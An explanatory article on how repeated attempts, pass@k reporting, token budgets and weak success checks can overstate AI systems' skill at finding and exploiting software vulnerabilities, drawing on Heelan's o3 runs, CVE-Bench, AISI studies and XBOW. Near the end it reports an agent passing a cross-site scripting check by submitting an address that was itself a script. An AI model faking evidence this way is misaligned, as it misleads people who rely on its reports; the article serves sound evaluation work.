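# How repeated attempts, selective reporting and tuning on the test overstate AI skill at finding software vulnerabilities

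## What is claimed when an AI system is said to find vulnerabilities?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a software vulnerability in its glossary as a weakness in a program that an attacker could exploit or trigger. Many vulnerabilities are small mistakes. For example, CGIF, a library for processing GIF images, relied on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, but a carefully built image can make the compressed data larger, and the program then writes past the end of its reserved memory (a buffer overflow). The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found this flaw during work that Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026.

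A zero-day is a flaw that a program's maintainers do not yet know about. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Others use it differently, and CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* warns that two people can agree that something is a zero-day without realising that they define the term differently. For claims about AI, it matters whether the maintainers already knew of a flaw, because a model may have memorised the published description of an old one.

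A proof of concept is an input or procedure that shows a flaw is real, such as an image file that crashes CGIF. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as run their own code. Getting from one to the other can take a lot of work. In *EXPLOITBENCH*, Lee and Brumley (2026) divided this work into 16 capabilities that a computer can check, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, and tested AI models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The eight publicly available models routinely caused crashes, but only one of them ran arbitrary code, and it did so on a single flaw.

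A report that an AI found a serious vulnerability does not show that the AI can break into the software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it rates a bug as high-severity from its crash symptoms, generally without building an exploit, and that in most cases one such bug is not enough to compromise the browser.

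There is no longer serious doubt that AI systems can find real flaws in software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) concluded in *SoK*, a survey from NIST and two universities, that by November 2026 AI systems had found and confirmed vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention, and that the best systems' reports proved valid about as often as an expert's. Mozilla reports that Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of those 423, 271 were for bugs that Mozilla credits to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. How much any such result shows about the system that produced it remains an open question.

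### One run of a bug-finding agent

An agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a possible flaw, chooses an action to test it, looks at the result and revises its idea. It then writes a report that names the type of flaw and its location in the code. The tools let the model search source files and run the program, and often include a fuzzer, which feeds software huge amounts of random input to see what breaks.

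Carlini and colleagues describe a run on GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. They gave Claude the source code and standard tools inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Claude tried fuzzing and then read through the code, but neither turned up anything significant. It then looked through the project's change history and found a security-related change. It worked out what the change had done, then searched for other places that called the same function and might still have the old problem. It found one and built a file that makes GhostScript crash.

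The crash matters because a model can also write a fluent report about a flaw that does not exist, which is a false positive. Each claimed flaw therefore needs a success check (some researchers say "oracle") that is independent of the model's own judgment. This can be a crash detector, a comparison with the repaired program or a human reviewer. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are fairly easy to check. Either the program crashes, or a sanitizer (a tool that watches a running program for illegal uses of memory) reports an error. Claude then sorted the crashes and removed duplicates, and human researchers validated what remained.

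A run, or attempt, is one complete try of this sort, from fresh start to final answer. The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up its scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. A configuration is one combination of model, scaffold, prompt, settings and budgets. Each result comes from a configuration, so crediting it to the model alone can be misleading. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 was the only public model that ran arbitrary code, and it did so only inside OpenAI's own command-line tool. With the scaffold that the researchers used for every model, it stopped one step short of doing so on the same flaw.

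Testers limit an AI system's effort with two budgets. The token budget caps the length of a single run, counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The attempt budget is the number of runs allowed per task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the same amount of computing can go into one long run, which gives the agent room to notice and fix its mistakes, or into several shorter runs, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks that a system solves in a single run, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k runs. The two scores can differ widely for the same system on the same tasks.

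### Known flaws and unknown ones

Evidence about this skill comes from benchmarks and from hunts. These benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, usually built around known flaws. CyberGym, for example, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, and an agent succeeds mainly by writing an input that reproduces the crash a vulnerability causes. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* cites a CyberGym success rate of 84.5% for the coding agent Claude Code running GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model.

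In a benchmark, the tester knows the right answers and the number of tasks, and so can count the system's successes against everything it tried. But the task may be easier than the real job (Lee and Brumley, for instance, give the agent the patch that repaired the flaw), and the answers may have leaked into the model's training data. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce a high percentage of Firefox's past vulnerabilities. Because of possible leakage, they could not tell how far to trust this result, so they had the model look for new flaws in the current version.

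When an agent hunts for unknown flaws in software, a confirmed find is strong evidence that it can do the real job at least once. But nobody can count the flaws it missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems by precision, the share of delivered results that prove correct, and separately record any figure for recall, the share of existing flaws that a system finds. This is sensible, but precision is a poor measure of productivity, since an agent that reports only one flaw a year has perfect precision if that report is correct.

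A hunt's rate of discovery also depends on the denominator. The Firefox hunt covered nearly 6,000 source files and led to 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities, which is roughly one vulnerability for every five reports, or one for every 270 files. Neither figure is a success rate per run.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about ability, although people often present it as a direct measurement. Treating a score of 84.5% on CyberGym as a measure of skill at finding vulnerabilities assumes that reproducing a known crash and discovering an unknown flaw draw on much the same ability, which may be true but can't be established from the score.

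### Existence, rate and comparison claims

Announcements in this field make, or appear to make, three kinds of claim. An existence claim is that the system found a particular flaw. A rate claim is that it finds a certain share of such flaws per attempt. A comparison claim is that it finds more than some other model, tool or person. The same evidence can support these claims to very different degrees, as an invented example shows.

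Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times on the current version of an image library, each time from a fresh start. In 97 runs, the agent gives up, runs out of tokens or reports something that the success check rejects. In the other three, it produces a file that crashes the library. All three files trigger the same bug, and the maintainers confirm that it is a real vulnerability they had not known about.

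The crash file and the maintainers' confirmation establish that the bug exists. The 97 failures don't weaken that claim, and more failures wouldn't either.

The rate claim has weaker support. Three successes in 100 suggest a rate of 3% per run, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That range applies only to further runs of the same configuration on the same library. For image libraries in general, the log is evidence from only one library and one flaw, however many runs it contains. The company could fairly write "3 of 100 runs on this library succeeded", but not "our agent finds 3% of the flaws in image libraries", because nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed.

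The log contains no evidence for the comparison claim, because no other system ran. The ten years in which people and fuzzers missed the flaw in this library are a poor substitute. Nobody recorded how many hours they spent on that part of the code, and they may well have found other flaws that the agent would have missed. Even a proper comparison would not settle the matter at this scale. Suppose a second model also got 100 runs and found nothing. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would still go to the first by luck about one time in eight.

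A sentence such as "Our agent found a flaw that experts had missed for a decade" reports one find, but many readers will also take it as a claim about how often the agent finds flaws and how it compares with experts.

A claim is overstated when it is stronger than the evidence behind it. This can happen without anyone lying, since everything said about the image library may be true. It can also happen when the agent is good. The agent's true rate might be 8%, and a proper test might later show that it outperforms every rival, but a company that claimed this based on these 100 runs would still have overstated its case.

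Real figures can be misread in the same way. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 "candidates" on its public dashboard of flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, before any human review. "Claude found 38,000 vulnerabilities" would therefore be an overstatement, though Anthropic does not make that claim on the dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as real, which is good evidence of high skill. However, that rate applies only to the findings the firms reviewed. The programme gives priority to findings that look severe, so the rate for the rest could be higher or lower.

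### Testing too weakly

Tests can also understate what an AI system can do. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, budgets or further training to bring out a model's abilities. If testers do too little of it, the model can score below its real ability, which is called underelicitation.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have. The techniques it lists include giving the model a command line, building a scaffold around it, and generating several answers and picking the best. Picking the best of several answers can also inflate a score, if the score is published without mention of the other tries.

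The token budget matters a good deal in security tests. For AISI's March 2026 paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far longer runs than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve them. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out.

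A scaffold can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In Mozilla's early experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 analysed code without running it and produced too many false positives for the method to be practical. Results improved with agents that could build and run test cases, and Mozilla credits both better models and better scaffolds. The early audits can't show how much the older models would have found with the newer scaffold.

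Elicitation can also inflate a model's score. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that evaluators may underestimate a model or may overfit their elicitation, adjusting the system to particular test tasks until its score rises more than its performance on new tasks of the same kind. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, likewise hold that benchmarks can overstate what a system does in use, because they favour tasks that are easy to optimise for, and can understate it, because testers run them on low budgets.

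The invented agent could also have been underelicited. If its token budget had been too small to build a crash file, it would have failed in all 100 runs, and the claim "the agent cannot find flaws in this library" would have been false. A larger budget would not entirely remove the risk of this error, because an agent that succeeds in 3% of its runs still has about a one in twenty chance of failing in all 100.

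## How far can repeated attempts alone raise a success rate?

An agent with a 3% success rate is no better on its hundredth run than on its first. But once it has succeeded, "it solved the task" sounds much stronger than "it solves the task 3% of the time". How much repetition raises the reported success rate depends on the number of runs and on how the agent's successes are spread across the tasks.

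### From one attempt to many

Let p be the probability that a single run solves a given task. Each run then fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that each starts afresh and learns nothing from the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 3%, that is 26% with ten runs and 78% with 50. The first success takes 1/p runs on average, or about 33. The formula no longer applies if the runs share notes, or if someone reads the failures and rewrites the prompt, because p then changes from run to run.

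In practice nobody knows p. A tester has n recorded runs, of which c succeeded, and could simply put c/n into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out that this estimate is biased (on average it comes out too low). They use a different one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all sets of k recorded runs that contain no success. This estimate is right on average, but it needs at least k runs and becomes crude as k approaches n. When k equals n, the estimate is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did.

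A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its tasks, and two systems with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose systems A and B both have a pass@1 of 10%. System A has a 10% chance of solving each task on any run, so its pass@50 is 99.5%. System B always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@50 is still 10%.

Most systems fall in between. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that one of their models solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per try. The average success rate is 36% with one try. It rises to 63% with ten tries, mostly because of the middle problem, and to 80% with 100 tries, when the hardest problem still has only a 39% chance of being solved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. On each maths problem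 they examined, the chance of success quickly approached certainty with more tries, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems improved much more slowly, because some problems had tiny values of p. The number of such problems determines how fast the average rises at large k.

The best settings also depend on k, the number of tries. Chen and colleagues tested different values of temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are. For one model, the best value was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for 100 tries. Variety helps over many tries because only one answer has to be correct. A developer's pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different settings.

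Repeated attempts can change which model ranks higher. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on real bug reports from software projects. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%, so the open model came out ahead only when its 250 attempts were compared with the other system's one.

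However, comparing models on unequal numbers of attempts can be fair. In Brown and colleagues' cost comparison, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. Single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. A user who cares about cost and has automatic tests to pick out the correct fix has good reason to prefer the five DeepSeek attempts.

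### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, an unusually complete record of repeated attempts at a security task. (CVE numbers identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue.) Heelan had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. During one kind of login, ksmbd can release the memory that holds a user's details and then keep using it, a mistake called a use-after-free. He used this flaw as a test for OpenAI's o3 model.

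Each run was a single query to the model, with no tools or agent loop. Heelan supplied about 3,300 lines of code: the part of ksmbd that handles this type of request, the functions it calls, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. The prompt told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, explained what ksmbd does, and urged it to report nothing rather than a false positive.

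In 100 runs per model, o3 found the flaw 8 times, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan also counts 66 runs in which o3 reported no bug, and 28 false positives. The three figures for o3 add up to 102, not 100. A couple of runs with two reports each could explain this, though Heelan does not mention any. The discrepancy barely changes o3's success rate, which is 8% out of 100 runs and 7.8% out of 102.

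This was easier than finding the flaw from scratch. The prompt named the right class of bug, and Heelan followed the function calls three levels deep because that was enough to include all the relevant code. Choosing that depth required already knowing the flaw. He wanted to see how o3 might perform inside an automated tool that works through the program one request type at a time. The set-up suits that purpose reasonably well, but the 8% figure does not measure how often o3 finds flaws in the Linux kernel.

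Heelan then made the task harder by supplying the code for all request types at once, about 12,000 lines. With this input, o3 found the known flaw in 1 of 100 runs. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as 8 successful runs against 1 about one time in thirty, so the longer input probably lowered p. The configuration therefore includes how much code a person has already removed from the input.

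Among the other outputs from the larger test, Heelan noticed a report of a similar but new flaw, which became CVE-2025-37899. When two connections share a session and one logs off, ksmbd may free memory that the other is still using. The claim that o3 found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel is sound, but finding the flaw took 100 runs and a person to read the output, which Heelan estimated had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50.

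The table puts the smaller test's observed rates of 8% and 3% into the simple formula to show how a lead changes with the number of attempts allowed.

| Runs allowed (k) | o3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 56.6% | 26.3% | 30.3 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 81.1% | 45.6% | 35.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 98.5% | 78.2% | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

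As the number of runs increases, the ratio between the models' success rates shrinks steadily, but the gap in percentage points grows until about 20 runs and then closes. A company that wanted to advertise o3 could report pass@20, and a competitor could report pass@200 and call the models equal, without either making an arithmetic error.

The estimate that Chen and colleagues recommend gives almost the same values for ten runs, 58% and 27%. For 50 runs it gives 99.7% and 88%. The two methods are both reasonable, but they differ by ten points on Sonnet 3.7 at 50 runs because both rely on only three successes.

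Heelan describes o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7 on this benchmark. That fairly describes the counts, 8 successes in 100 runs against 3 in 100, but they are weak evidence that o3 is better. The 95% confidence intervals, 3.5% to 15.2% for o3 and 0.6% to 8.5% for Sonnet 3.7, overlap, and if the models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in five. Extrapolating to more attempts increases the uncertainty, since Sonnet 3.7's interval corresponds to a pass@50 anywhere from 27% to 99%.

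### The 87% headline

One of the best-known early results on AI hacking is a pass@5 score. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple agent built around GPT-4 on 15 one-day vulnerabilities in real software. These are flaws that are already public but that some systems have not yet patched. The agent received the public description of each flaw and had to exploit it.

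According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 "is capable of exploiting 87%" of the flaws. The results table lists that figure, 86.7%, under pass@5, meaning that the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five tries. The overall success rate across all tries, listed in the next column, was 40.0%. "Capable of" is defensible wording for the higher number, but a reader who took 87% as the chance that a single try works would be wrong by a factor of more than two. With only 15 flaws, the 95% interval around 87% is also wide, from about 60% to 98%.

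Fang and colleagues used the lower success rate, 40%, to estimate the cost of a successful exploit. A run cost $3.52 on average, which gave $8.80 per success. Dividing by 87% would have given about $4.

The result also concerns exploitation much more than discovery. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%. Given five tries per flaw, it identified the correct vulnerability in a third of cases but exploited only one of the 15 flaws.

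The same research group then tried teams of specialised agents on flaws without giving them descriptions. *xOffense* (2025) gives the teams' results on 14 web flaws as up to 42% at pass@5 and 18% at pass@1. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) followed with a larger benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications, and each agent, running on GPT-4o, got five runs at each flaw. The paper's figures for the best result are all far below 87%, but they conflict. Its introduction gives 13% within five attempts when the agents have a description, while its results section gives 13% without a description and 25% with one.

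*PenForge* (2026) reports both pass@1 and pass@5 on CVE-Bench for several agents that were not given descriptions of the flaws. The benefit of repetition varies widely among them. The last column of the table below gives what each agent's pass@5 would have been if every flaw had been equally hard for it.

| Agent and test | Source | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 if all flaws were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
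| GPT-4 agent, 15 described flaws | Fang and colleagues | 40% | 87% | 92% |
| Agent teams, 14 web flaws | *xOffense* | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| PenForge, CVE-Bench | *PenForge* | 20.5% | 30% | 68% |
| T-Agent, CVE-Bench | *PenForge* | 8% | 10% | 34% |
| AutoGPT, CVE-Bench | *PenForge* | 3% | 10% | 14% |

T-Agent is a version of the earlier agent teams. Its 8% success rate comes from 16 successes in 200 runs, all on the same four flaws. It succeeded in 80% of its runs on those four and in none on the other 36, so extra attempts barely raised its success rate. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, also solved four flaws but succeeded in only six of its 200 runs. T-Agent therefore leads by 8% to 3% with one attempt, but both reach 10% with five. The figures published by Zhu and colleagues differ somewhat and put AutoGPT ahead at five attempts.

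Successes also cluster on a few model-flaw pairs in tests of newer models. *ReproBench* (2026) scored five models by the best of three runs on each of 30 known flaws, for a total of 150 pairs. In eight pairs, the model achieved a nearly complete reproduction on the real target, and 16 of the 24 runs on those pairs triggered the flaw. Giving every model more tries would probably have raised the success rate less than the simple formula suggests.

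Scores for known flaws have risen a lot since 2024. *FORGE* (2026) cites a system called CVE-GENIE that reproduced 51% of 841 known flaws at $2.77 each. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym and 39.5% on another benchmark, ExploitGym. CyberGym covers about a hundred times as many flaws as the test behind the similar 2024 headline score, and its goal is easier because the AI only has to cause a crash.

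Readers can compare such scores only if they know the budgets. *CT0* (2026) argues that a score on Cybench, a popular set of hacking puzzles, "measures the budget as much as the model" if the tester does not state the budget. It also argues that nobody should plot a best-of-k result on the same axis as a pass@1 result. Reports still commonly mix the two kinds of result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives an average success rate of 59% on one suite, but for another it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". Both measures are legitimate, but the second depends on how many tries the model had.

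### Longer runs and more runs

Counting only one short run would be a mistake. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when they used more than 10 million tokens, so a run that stops too early may have no chance of solving those tasks.

AISI found that the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Older models had tended to get stuck, and more tokens mostly added expense, but models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only around $10 on average.

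The effect is large on long tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no levelling off. In AISI's later tests of one of the paper's two scenarios, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the best models, this estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million.

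In the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, longer runs raise p and more runs raise k. If a task needs 30 million tokens, p is zero for a run limited to 5 million, so the formula gives zero for every k. A single run of 30 million tokens might still succeed.

A tester with a fixed token budget may have to choose between one long run and many short ones, and the average success rate alone doesn't show which would score higher. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. One long run would use as many tokens as 25 short ones. If the model has a 5% chance on every task in each short run, 25 of them would bring its score to 72%, well above the 30% from one long run. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, the short runs would leave its score at 5%.

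McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, calculated scores for one long run and for ten runs a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens, though not on security tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the ten short runs raised the score from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, they raised it only from 67% to 70%, and only when the total exceeded about 23 million tokens. Below that, each short run had too few tokens to make progress. On some tasks, the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

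Finding vulnerabilities resembles the software tasks more than the exam questions, since the agent has to explore code and build on what it has learned. Long runs therefore probably matter a good deal. In the same work, all ten models tested on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the number of short runs needed to match one long run may not be the same for security as for mathematics or medicine.

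A long run can also contain many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within one run on the non-security tasks, and in one condition they told it whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback and the chance to answer again doubled the score of the first answers. Such a "single run" is closer to pass@k than to one attempt. In the security tests, the models also learned whether they had completed the task. This is realistic when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit, but papers should disclose it when they publish the score.

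*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though more for some models than others. It found no meaningful improvement from extra spending or more tool calls on a benchmark of defensive work.

The choice between pass@1 and pass@k depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can retry unnoticed and can tell when an attack has worked needs only one success, as does a maintainer who runs an agent overnight with a reliable crash detector. For them, a pass@50 of 98% is useful, and pass@1 would understate the threat or the benefit. Pass@1 is the better measure for someone who has to read every report by hand or who gets one chance before an alarm goes off.

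Evaluators can report effort alongside ability. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. AISI found that this cost falls as the token budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, which excludes most lucky successes.

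### What blind search would find

Even a large pass@k can reflect very little skill. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible output a non-zero probability will solve every problem if it gets unlimited tries. In their test on a set of maths problems, Pythia-160M, a tiny model, answered 0.27% correctly with one try per problem. With 10,000 tries per problem, it produced the correct final answer at least once for 57% of them. Final answers to maths problems are often short, so wrong reasoning can lead to a correct one by accident.

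On competitive programming problems, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 tries. Guessing a program that passes a full set of tests is much harder than guessing a correct numerical answer. A high pass@k is therefore stronger evidence of skill on tasks where guessing rarely works.

To find out how much guessing contributes, a tester needs a baseline method that has little or no understanding of the code but gets the same number of tries and the same success check. Suppose a blind guess finds a certain flaw one time in 200. With 500 tries, guessing would find it 92% of the time, and an agent that succeeds in 8% of its runs would almost always find it. The two would look similar, although the agent is 16 times as likely to succeed on each try. With a thousand tries, the number of runs Anthropic made in its search of the OpenBSD operating system, guessing would find the flaw 99% of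 the time.

For memory errors, the natural baseline is a fuzzer, which finds real flaws by trying many inputs, without understanding the program. Heelan says it is more useful to think of language models as something like fuzzing, "where you are sampling from a distribution", than to argue about whether they reason. If a fuzzer finds the same crash for the same money, the agent has still found a real flaw, but this is weak evidence that it can do something older tools cannot.

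Published baselines are often weaker than they look. Fang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two widely used security scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, and reported a 0% success rate for both. But they could not run the scanners on several of the 15 flaws, some of which were in Python packages that such tools do not handle. They also note that the test required exploiting the flaws, which the scanners cannot do on their own.

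In CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues gave T-Agent access to sqlmap, a program that automatically finds and exploits one common type of database flaw. When agents received no description, database access made up 68% of T-Agent's successes, and the researchers attribute this to sqlmap. Because they compared three agents but did not test sqlmap by itself, it is unclear how much of T-Agent's lead at one attempt came from the language model and how much from a conventional tool that anyone could have run on the same web pages.

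A weaker model can also serve as a baseline. In Heelan's smaller test, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got the same code, the same hint about the type of bug and the same number of runs but never found it, so the hint and the repeated attempts were not enough on their own. If the two models had been equally good, a gap this large would have occurred less than 1% of the time.

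## Who separates real findings from false ones?

Pass@50 credits an agent with a success even if 49 of its 50 runs failed, but the user still has to work out which of the 50 outputs is right. In a search for unknown vulnerabilities, nobody knows the answer in advance, so a successful run helps only if there is a check that can distinguish it from the failures.

### Four true reports and fourteen false ones

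In Heelan's smaller test, o3 reported the real flaw in 8% of runs and produced a false report in 28%. If these rates hold and the runs are independent, o3 will almost certainly have reported the flaw after 50 runs, and will have produced, on average, four true reports and 14 false ones. After 200 runs, the averages are 16 and 56. The extra 150 runs add, on average, 42 false reports and no new finding, because all the true reports describe the same flaw.

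A report picked at random has a 22% chance (8 in 36) of being true, whether the reports come from 50 runs or 5,000. A reader who takes them in order will go through an average of 3.5 false reports before reaching a true one, and must still recognise it as true.

False alarms are a bigger problem when flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt illustrates this in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk for XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking agents. His example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people, so only about 1% of those who test positive are ill. Most places in a program contain no vulnerability either, so even a fairly accurate judge of code can raise mostly false alarms.

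The next table adds a check to Heelan's rates, assuming the check accepts every true report and some share of the false ones.

| Share of false reports that pass the check | False reports accepted after 50 runs | False reports accepted after 1,000 runs | Chance that the first accepted report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 14 | 280 | 22% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 28 | 74% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 2.8 | 97% |
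| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.28 | 99.7% |

A check that stops 99% of false reports is excellent for 50 runs but will probably let a few through over 1,000.

### The ceiling on resampling

The last column of the table stays the same however many runs there are. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, argued that this limits any method that reruns a model until an answer passes a check. Let a be the chance that a run gives a correct answer that passes, and b the chance that it gives a wrong answer that passes. If the user stops at the first pass, then:

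chance that the accepted answer is correct = a / (a + b)

More runs make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change this ratio for a given task. If a stronger model's rate of correct answers in a single run is higher than this ratio, the weaker model can't catch up, however many runs it gets.

The researchers tested this on short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests to select programs and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether those programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those written by stronger models. Several weaker models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

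They also worked out how many tries are worthwhile if a wrong answer does harm. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. This is because a model solves the easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false.

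The extreme case is flawless code, which makes up some of what an agent searches in a hunt. For that code, a is zero and every accepted report is false. If false reports are as common as in Heelan's test and 1% of them pass the check, 1,000 runs on flawless code have a 94% chance of producing at least one accepted "vulnerability".

The evidence from Stroebl and colleagues is limited to small coding tasks, and much of the gap came from tasks with poor tests. For some model families, the share of false positives rose only slowly with more tries, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. The argument also assumes that the user stops at the first answer that passes, whereas a team hunting for vulnerabilities can keep every report and check it again by other means. The ceiling disappears if b is zero, as with a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs.

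Later work has mostly refined the argument. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simplified case, that a check which rejects more wrong answers makes the chosen answer more likely to be correct. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) relates the loss from an imperfect check to the check's error rates and to how well the model's outputs cover the correct answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which draws on results from 175 software engineering agents, treats the check's errors as something to measure before deciding how far to rely on it. Its model also allows for errors that repeat when the same check runs again. Such errors matter for security work because a reviewer that misunderstands a piece of code may accept the same false report every time.

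### Checks that run the program

Of the ways to check for success, sanitizers leave the least to judgement. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the compiler inserts tests at risky points in the program, such as where it reads or writes memory, and a failed test stops the program. A persuasive explanation from the model does not affect the result.

Sanitizers miss every flaw that leaves memory intact, such as a forgotten permission check or a weak encryption method. For this reason, CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. To count as a real finding, a crash must also come from something an attacker could supply. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Bo Chen, 2026) describes a test for a known flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The test crashed as expected, but only because it called one of the library's functions with an empty argument,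 which crashes any version. CyberGym prevents this by letting the agent supply only an input file for a fixed program.

For web applications, separate code can check an agent's evidence. If an agent claims an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, XBOW asks it for two web requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. An ordinary program then sends both requests and measures the difference. For flaws that expose files, XBOW plants a long random string where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly gained access, because the string is too long to guess.

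Agents can sometimes fake weaker evidence. XBOW checked for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser, by opening a web address supplied by the agent and looking for a pop-up message. One agent supplied an address that was itself a script, so the pop-up appeared without any flaw in the site. Dolan-Gavitt lists two more such cases.

Replay can also confirm behaviour that the developers intended. Many home storage devices let their users read any file on the device, so an agent that retrieves a planted string from one hasn't necessarily found a flaw. A stricter check lets fewer false reports through but rejects more real flaws. For example, as proof that an agent can read any file, XBOW can accept a single request that returns the server's password file or, more strictly, demand a script that fetches whatever file the checker names.

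### Patched and unpatched versions

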